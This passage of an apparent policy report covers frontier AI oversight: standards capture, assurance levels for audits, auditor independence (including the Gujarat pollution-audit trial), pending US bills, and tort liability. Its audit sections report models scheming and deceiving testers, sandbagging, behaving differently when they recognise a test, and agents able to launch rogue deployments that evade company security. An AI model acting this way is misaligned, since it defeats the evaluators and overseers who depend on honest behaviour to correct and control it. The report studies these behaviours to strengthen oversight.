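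This could lead to the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry told The Information that this could create a new barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have little say in the rules.

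### Ways to limit capture

A standards body can reserve seats for people with no stake in the companies. In the open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, campaign groups concerned mainly with climate standards ask that no single interest dominate and that industry have no say in choosing the other representatives. But seats alone achieve little, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a university biologist has to fit the work around a job. The independent members would need pay, staff and access to the models, or they would depend on the companies for the facts they were meant to check.

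Publishing disagreements costs less. The same letter asks standards bodies to explain how they dealt with each comment, including their reasons for any rejection. If the biologist wanted 200 people in each group of an uplift trial and the committee chose 20, a published dissent would show auditors and courts that the committee knew about the weakness. It would also provide the evidence needed to apply Carpenter and Moss's test. The committee could still outvote the biologist every time, so publishing dissent helps only if someone with power reads it.

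A stronger approach is to set a public minimum. The law states what a standard must achieve, private experts work out how to achieve it, and officials refuse to recognise a standard that falls short. The EU uses this method for many products, and under the AI Act the Commission can write its own specifications for high-risk systems if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate ones. The new American policy on DNA orders has some of the same structure, since NIST will verify the screening systems that companies use. The minimum has to be specific, because a requirement to "manage the risk of biological weapons" would rule out almost nothing.

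Defenders of industry authorship reply that government rule-makers can be captured too, which was the subject of Stigler's theory. Khan notes that a competent public evaluator would have to hire from the AI companies, and staff who expect to return to those companies may be reluctant to offend them. NIST's AI centre also has a mandate to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is in tension with setting demanding tests. Khan writes that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." If a government body simply adopted the industry's benchmarks, its official name would make them look more independent than they were.

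This is a reason to watch government rule-makers closely, but it doesn't make private ones equally good. A federal agency that writes binding rules must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule that lacks a reasonable basis. A private body doesn't have to do any of this. Khan therefore recommends that industry contribute to published methods, that independent experts validate them, and that a public body keep final authority over the text.

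The uplift trial suggests that companies should help design the tests but not decide how much risk is acceptable. Their researchers know how to get the best performance from a model, how long novices need to learn to use it and which scoring methods are easy to game, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But they have no special knowledge of whether the public should accept a rise in novices' success rate from 10 to 25 per cent, and their employers would profit from a lenient limit.

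## What can an outside audit establish about an AI company?

A good standard for uplift trials would not help the public much if only the company checked its compliance. Several AI developers already let outsiders test their models to find out what a model can do, or tends to do, under certain conditions. Auditing a company is a broader job, because the auditor also has to find out how the company behaves, including what it does with models it never releases and whether its managers act on bad results.

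*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how such audits could work. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need secure access to a lot of information that the company doesn't publish. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in companies buying more audits, but the paper is open about what each kind of audit would miss.

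### Why testing one model is not enough

Suppose outsiders test a company's best-selling model and correctly find that it gives no serious help with biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this finding could still mislead people about the company:

- The company may have a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal version without safeguards.
- It may change the product after the test, for example by adding a search tool or loosening a filter, while the underlying model stays the same.
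- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A user might split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces and put them to the model in separate conversations.
- A thief may steal the weights and run the model without the filters that protect the public version.

An auditor who had tested only the customer version of OpenAI's models would have learned little about the danger that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

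Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's management and computing hardware as well as its models. Hardware matters partly because training a large model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide from someone who can see how the company uses its chips. Suppose the chips could have run for a combined 10 million hours over three months, and known training runs, experiments and customer use account for 8.5 million. The auditor would ask about the other 1.5 million. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or the company may have trained a model it did not mention.

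### Four levels of assurance

People who rely on an audit need to know how thorough it was, so Brundage and colleagues propose rating audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Access | Time | Cost | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Several versions of one model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring problems, if the company's own statements are true |
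| Moderate (AAL-2) | Deeper access to the main systems; logs, incident records and safety documents; staff in several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice, in the areas sampled |
| High (AAL-3) | Every model's weights, training data, and all relevant decisions and staff | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
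| Very high (AAL-4) | Tamper-evident records of computing; short-notice inspections by several teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even by a determined and well-funded company |

In January 2026, the authors thought that limited audits were already possible and that moderate ones could be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, audits that provide high assurance might follow in early 2027, and ones that provide very high assurance late that year. They recommend limited audits as a minimum for all frontier developers and moderate audits as the next goal for the most advanced of them.

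Cost should not be the main obstacle to an audit, since $1 million is only about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Companies have better reason to worry about their secrets, because auditors need to see information that rivals and foreign spies would like to steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. Firms considering a merger already use similar precautions when they examine each other's confidential records.

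### One claim at each level

A company might claim that its model is below its biological-weapon threshold, which it has set at triple the success rate of novices who have only the internet. It reports that novices using the model in its uplift trial showed a smaller increase.

In a limited audit, the auditor gets a few weeks with the model and a summary of the company's trial. Suppose the auditor's experts switch off the filters, try 300 times to get usable instructions for a weapon and fail every time. This is reassuring, but if one attempt in a hundred would succeed on average, 300 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. A more skilled attacker might also use methods the experts didn't think of. The auditor could conclude that these tests revealed no serious help with weapons, and that nothing obvious contradicted the company's account. If the company had run two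 trials and mentioned only the one with the better result, the auditor would probably not find out.

A moderate audit takes months. The auditor reads the trial's records, interviews the staff who ran it and repeats a sample of the company's other tests. The auditor also confirms that the model on sale is the one the company tested, and looks for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor could then conclude that the company ran the trial as it described, that the result fell below the threshold, and that managers followed their own procedure before the release. Such an audit has a good chance of catching careless work or selectively chosen results, but a company determined to deceive could still keep a second trial, or a second model, out of the records the auditor samples.

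In a high-assurance audit, the auditors can examine every model. They could train one further on biological data to see what a thief might do with it. They also monitor large training runs as they happen and check how the company uses its computing power. They could then conclude that none of the company's models crosses the threshold, that it has no large undisclosed model, and that they would notice if either fact changed. But they would still have to assume that nobody had tampered with their monitoring equipment.

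At the highest level of auditing, the auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams check the chips and their records for tampering and inspect buildings without warning, so that they can reach the same conclusion without trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty, and think the United States and China might eventually need audits like this to trust each other's promises on AI.

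Even an audit at that level would not establish that a tripling is the right threshold. The auditors could be almost certain that the model fell below the company's threshold when that threshold was much too high. They would also not know how well a trial with harmless tasks predicts a real attack. A more thorough audit mainly removes doubts about the company's honesty and care, and does much less to resolve doubts about the science.

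### Tests by governments and by Apollo Research

The British and American governments' AI institutes have concentrated on testing models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. In 2025, for example, the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British institute non-public versions of its systems, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. The public learned of this work mainly from OpenAI's summary.

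The American centre's recent work is harder to judge. Officials get up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in a draft of the June 2026 executive order, according to PPC Land. The rules for the tests remain secret, although Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump in September to release them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Officials can still make a model safer by telling its developer what to fix, but their tests offer little reassurance to people who don't know what they tested for.

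Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this embarrassing advice in its safety report, where it also said it had since largely fixed the problem. But because Apollo tested an early version, its findings did not directly apply to the model that customers received.

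### METR's reviews of companies

Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at the limited level. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR drafts of that argument, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public.

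METR then tried a similar exercise across the industry. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very resistant to the companies' security measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

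Four months after the assessment period, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. It was the kind of danger METR had been worried about, although it was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

The companies could not veto METR's public report, but they could remove their own confidential information from it. METR disclosed these removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing. If one of the four had left after reading a bad private assessment, readers would have seen three acceptable results and not known about the fourth. All four stayed, but METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

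METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show more clearly what an auditor can add to a model test. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company also shared the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support the conclusion, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

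METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence beyond Anthropic's original report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An auditor who tested only the model would have confirmed Anthropic's conclusion and missed the poor reasoning behind it. This matters because the company may use the same reasoning on a more dangerous model.

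The closest thing to an audit of a company against its own framework came in November, when METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how Anthropic's public and private reports differed. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but only someone who had read both reports could tell how much it left out.

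Readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason, since publishing it could make the AI race faster. But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which fits best.

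These reviews also varied greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it removed nothing. The November work drew on extensive additional data and seems to have gone beyond the limited level on one danger. Readers of a news report that METR had "reviewed" Anthropic would not know which kind of review METR had done.

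### What auditors still struggle to measure

Better access does not help much if the tests are poor. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the skills models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score cannot show how much more it could do. Harder tasks take longer to write, and researchers must also find skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

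Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo tried to assess Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026. It found no new kinds of serious misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. According to a machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR had similar concerns about Anthropic's own tests. Auditors can make their tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning or study records of real use, but they need the company's help for most of this.

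Audit results can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An auditor might examine a company's management once a year and each major release as it comes out, while using software to check continuously for changes to the company's filters. Almost all the assessments described here covered only a single point in time.

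Finally, auditors lack agreed standards to check companies against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications, but the accord's timetable supports the criticism. Stan reports that the six companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring their auditors. They will therefore choose auditors before settling what the auditors should check.

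Finding suitable people may be difficult too. Desai notes that a good audit needs both AI specialists, who understand how models fail, and professional auditors, who know how to examine management and records. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), lists quality, skills and access to information among the main problems in the market for AI audits.

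Open-ended investigation would still be necessary even with agreed standards. CDT (2025) found that a check against a defined standard can give a compelling reason to act, such as by keeping a product off the market. But investigators who start from a particular harm can discover that the usual methods are not good enough. An auditor who only followed a checklist might have confirmed that OpenAI monitored its riskiest work without noticing that it had left other internal tests unmonitored.

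### What state laws require

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, adds that the statute sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. An audit would still establish little if the framework it checks against is vague.

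California's SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators, but two laws from 2026 prepare for a more formal system, starting with the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the state's term for bodies that would check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The register could keep out incompetent firms. Depending on how officials interpret "audit", it could also burden small non-profit groups, which have done much of the useful work so far.

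New York's final law requires no outside audit, so its oversight office will have to rely mainly on what companies report. Virginia has no comparable law on frontier models, but it has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

Requiring audits may not be enough. In 2021 New York City passed a law that made employers get audits of AI tools used in hiring. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. CDT warns that a badly designed system of AI audits could likewise overlook the most important causes of risk, or protect companies more than the public. A state could repeat the mistake with frontier AI if it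 required audits of released models but not of models that companies use internally.

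## Who should choose and pay the auditors?

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own outside auditor. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and the company can then look for a more lenient one. This can bias an audit even without bribery, because the auditor may decide every unclear case in the company's favor, and an audit of a frontier AI developer involves many unclear cases.

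Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. An honest report that loses the client costs the auditor $1 million. A falsely reassuring report would cost it $4 million in lawsuits and lost business if discovered, but the chance of discovery is one in twenty, so the expected cost is only $200,000. The auditor does better financially by softening the report. If somebody else assigns and pays the auditor, an honest report costs it nothing, so it no longer has this reason to soften the report. Regular re-checks would also work if they raised the chance of discovery to one in three, since the expected cost of a false report would then be about $1.33 million, more than the $1 million lost by being honest.

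### The rating agencies before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

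The credit rating agencies' mistakes came from poor models of the housing market as well as the conflict of interest. An honest agency with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. But an agency that improved its models and became stricter would have lost business to its rivals. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have an independent board assign agencies to new securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

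### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm assigns the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a private firm measure their pollution each year and report it to the state's pollution control board. The plants chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the board, of a system in which plants did not choose their auditors.

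The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for the new system and left the others under the old one. They made three changes for the first group:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not withhold payment.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same chimneys and drains again.

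In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The re-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where a plant could pass without raising suspicion. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported much more honestly under the new one. These firms therefore knew how to measure pollution properly, but the old system gave them a reason to misreport it.

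The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board because it could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

Plants in the new system got all three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks. Still, a randomised trial of this size is much stronger evidence than the case histories that most arguments about auditors rely on. Gujarat began assigning environmental auditors at random in 2015.

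### What carries over to AI

A public body could easily separate auditors' pay from the companies they audit by charging each developer a fee and paying the auditors from the pooled fees.

Random assignment is harder here because only six companies signed the accord and few organisations can examine a frontier developer in any depth. If three auditors were qualified and one had recently advised the company, the lottery would choose between the other two, and the company would soon know both well. A public body could still choose the auditor, with or without a lottery, and change it every few years. The main benefit is that the company could no longer punish an auditor by replacing it.

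Re-checking an AI audit is harder than re-measuring smoke. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the same model, but two honest teams might get different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Gujarat also had a legal limit for particulates, whereas AI developers set their own thresholds, and some of the evidence in an AI audit is judgement about a company's management. A re-check could catch an auditor who invented or left out a result, but would be much less useful against one who kept interpreting ambiguous evidence in the client's favour.

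The researchers had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could also see that suspiciously many fell just below the limit. Six AI companies are too few to show such a pattern, and a single figure just under a threshold, such as METR's 1.97 for Anthropic, is not evidence that anyone adjusted it.

AI auditors depend on companies for access as well as money. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore has little financial reason to please them, but it still needs their permission to see internal models and private records. A company can punish an unpaid auditor by not inviting it back. Alongside the three changes from Gujarat, AI auditors would therefore need a legal right of access that the company cannot withdraw after a bad report.

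### Four possible arrangements

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Protection of secrets | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor chosen by the company | Weak, since the company can replace it | Potentially high, but the accord sets no qualifications | Strong, through contracts and work on the company's premises | High, through the hope of repeat business |
| Industry body | Moderate with a public supervisor, weak without one | High, since members can lend staff | Moderate, since rivals run the body | High, especially with few members |
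| Public examiners inside companies | Strong at first, but familiarity may weaken it | Depends on what government can pay | Strong, since documents can stay on site | Moderate; moving examiners regularly would help |
| Government review before release | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | Uneven between agencies | Strong in security agencies | Moderate, and hard to detect if the rules are secret |

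A company that chooses its own auditor can find people who understand its systems, and it will be franker with people it trusts. An independent board committee could do the hiring, as audit committees do for the accounts of American listed companies. But those companies' auditors also answer to a public board, created after the Enron scandal, which inspects samples of their work and can fine them. The AI accord provides for such a committee but not for similar inspections.

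FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has its own examiners and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. Its members fund it, but there are more than 3,000 of them, so few could threaten its budget by objecting to an inspection. If six AI companies shared the costs of a similar body equally, each would supply a sixth of its income. But size and legal powers don't guarantee vigilance. A review commissioned by FINRA found in 2009 that between 2003 and 2005 it had received several credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraud and had not pursued them properly.

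Another option is to place public examiners inside the companies, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed in November 2026. American regulators already do this at the largest banks and at nuclear power stations. Examiners who are there every day can ask about a problem before anyone has written a polished account of it, and they can read secret documents on site. But they may come to see things as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years.

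Examiners also need somebody to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to admit embedded evaluators, but a company that invites evaluators can presumably ask them to leave. In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that assess AI systems, published a letter on the minimum conditions for such work, which has more than 200 signatures. According to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), the letter calls for those conditions to be standardised and enforced. Pielemeier compared it with three other open letters, including one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier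 AI companies, and found that all four treated independent oversight as essential. But few people had signed more than one, and the organisers had not coordinated their demands. Pielemeier's organisation helped run one of the letters.

On 1 October, two days after the accord, the Oversight Board addressed the people building AI in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board itself illustrates the difficulty of staying independent of a company that pays for its own oversight. Meta created the Board to review the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the Board will eventually need Meta to top up the trust. Meta has agreed to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject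 recommendations about its general policies.

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its Oversight Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily, but could not reverse them. A trust could protect an AI auditor's income, as one does for the Board, but this would not help much if the auditor could rule only on individual models while the company remained free to rewrite its safety framework.

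### Review before release

Government testing before release would take the choice of assessor away from the company. The current American scheme is voluntary, so a company can avoid review by not submitting its model. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through secure testing before deployment and would set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

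King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. Developers would not need the government's approval to release it, and they would not have to fix anything the agency found. A company could therefore release a model two days after receiving a damning result. The government would still learn from the review what to expect, which is useful for preparing defences.

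The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The bill's text (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Unlike California's computing threshold, this definition would cover a dangerous model that took little computing to train. But somebody would have to assess a model's abilities to know whether the law covered it.

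Warner's separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board. On 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so his objection doesn't show that most senators opposed it. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

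Other senators want stronger powers. A 2025 bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The penalty would be at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A September draft from Senate negotiators would let the government block a release but also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

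A power to block releases would do the most to stop a dangerous model, but it would also make officials' mistakes more harmful. They could delay useful products for months, or use the power to favour a politically connected company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines private auditors with public supervision. It sets out two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

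| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Auditor | An independent firm with proven competence | Also a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Question for the auditor | Has the company followed its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
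| Frequency | Yearly | A report at least every six months |

The second question matters more, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which California's law does not let officials do. The verifier would examine models the company uses only internally. It would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for a softer version before officials saw it.

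Developers would still choose and pay their auditors. For the yearly audit, the bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still hope that the company will hire it again next year. The bill gives licensed verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored.

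This threat could make verifiers more honest, but it might also lead them to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves. The bill's standard would be hard to apply, because it treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

Nat Purser, policy director of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but wanted some improvements. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked that a federal law at least require independent audits against standards written by the government and preserve states' right to go further.

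The House has moved slowly. As of 24 August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face intrusion (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, Amodei was still calling on Congress to pass rules for frontier AI. Warner's bills and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes them.

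If the sponsors have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, they could bring it closer to the Gujarat system with fairly small changes. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would already license the verifiers and collect fees from developers to run a public register. It could also assign a verifier to each company, pay the verifier from a similar fee, and have a second team repeat some of the verifier's tests.

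## Could liability make firms pay for the harm they risk?

An audit can reveal that an AI company is taking a dangerous risk, but if disaster follows, people outside the company still bear most of the cost. Tort law can shift part of that cost back to the company by letting people sue for the injuries and losses it causes them. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent harm even when no inspector is watching, and it can choose the cheapest effective safeguards.

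The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this the main advantage of liability because it directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law could address frontier risks only to a limited extent and should mostly fill gaps until government regulation arrives.

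### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Lawyers often explain this standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

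Suppose a developer tests AI agents that can hack. Without full monitoring, the agents have a one-in-twenty chance each year of breaking into another company and doing $100 million of damage, an expected harm of $5 million. Monitoring every test would cost $2 million and stop four in five of these break-ins, preventing $4 million of expected harm. A developer that skips the monitoring is therefore negligent. A second monitoring team that costs another $1.5 million and halves the remaining risk would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm, so reasonable care does not require it.

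The answer depends heavily on the probability. If the company's experts persuade the court that the chance was one in two hundred, full monitoring would have prevented only $400,000 of expected harm, so skipping it was reasonable. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about an accident that has never happened. The burden is usually easier to establish than the probability. For example, OpenAI's published estimate of the extra computing its new monitoring needs would help a plaintiff price that safeguard.

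### How voluntary rules become evidence

Few judges or juries do this sum explicitly, and they often look at what other companies do instead. But a company can follow common practice and still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also decided, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and held the tugs' owner liable.

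Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the judgment rested on comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one. They conclude that voluntary AI standards, such as NIST's guidance on managing risk, already carry some legal force. A developer that didn't monitor all its internal tests would struggle to call its conduct reasonable if most leading developers did, and it could not defend itself merely by showing that none of the others did either.

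A plaintiff can often use a company's own safety policy against it. California courts have long let juries consider a defendant's internal safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking a rule does not prove negligence by itself. New York gives more protection to companies with ambitious rules. Its highest court said in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking a rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care.

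A company might respond by writing weaker policies, but negligence law gives it less reason to do so than California's SB 53 does, because the court applies its own standard of care rather than the company's. If two developers stopped their safety tests early, a plaintiff would have better evidence against the one with a precise framework, but the one with a vague framework could also lose. A company that wrote a sensible rule and followed it can also use that as evidence in its defense. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce a company's liability.

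Liability probably discourages candid internal records. A memo about a specific danger helps staff fix it, but if nobody does, the memo is evidence that the company knew. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less down. American evidence law removes a similar disincentive to making safety improvements after an accident, because plaintiffs generally cannot use those improvements to prove that the company was careless. It gives no equivalent general protection to warnings that staff wrote before the accident.

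### The case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that American law has two main shortcomings. It requires victims to prove negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss meant to punish or deter the defendant.

Strict liability would remedy the first, because the company would pay for the harm however careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where an injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

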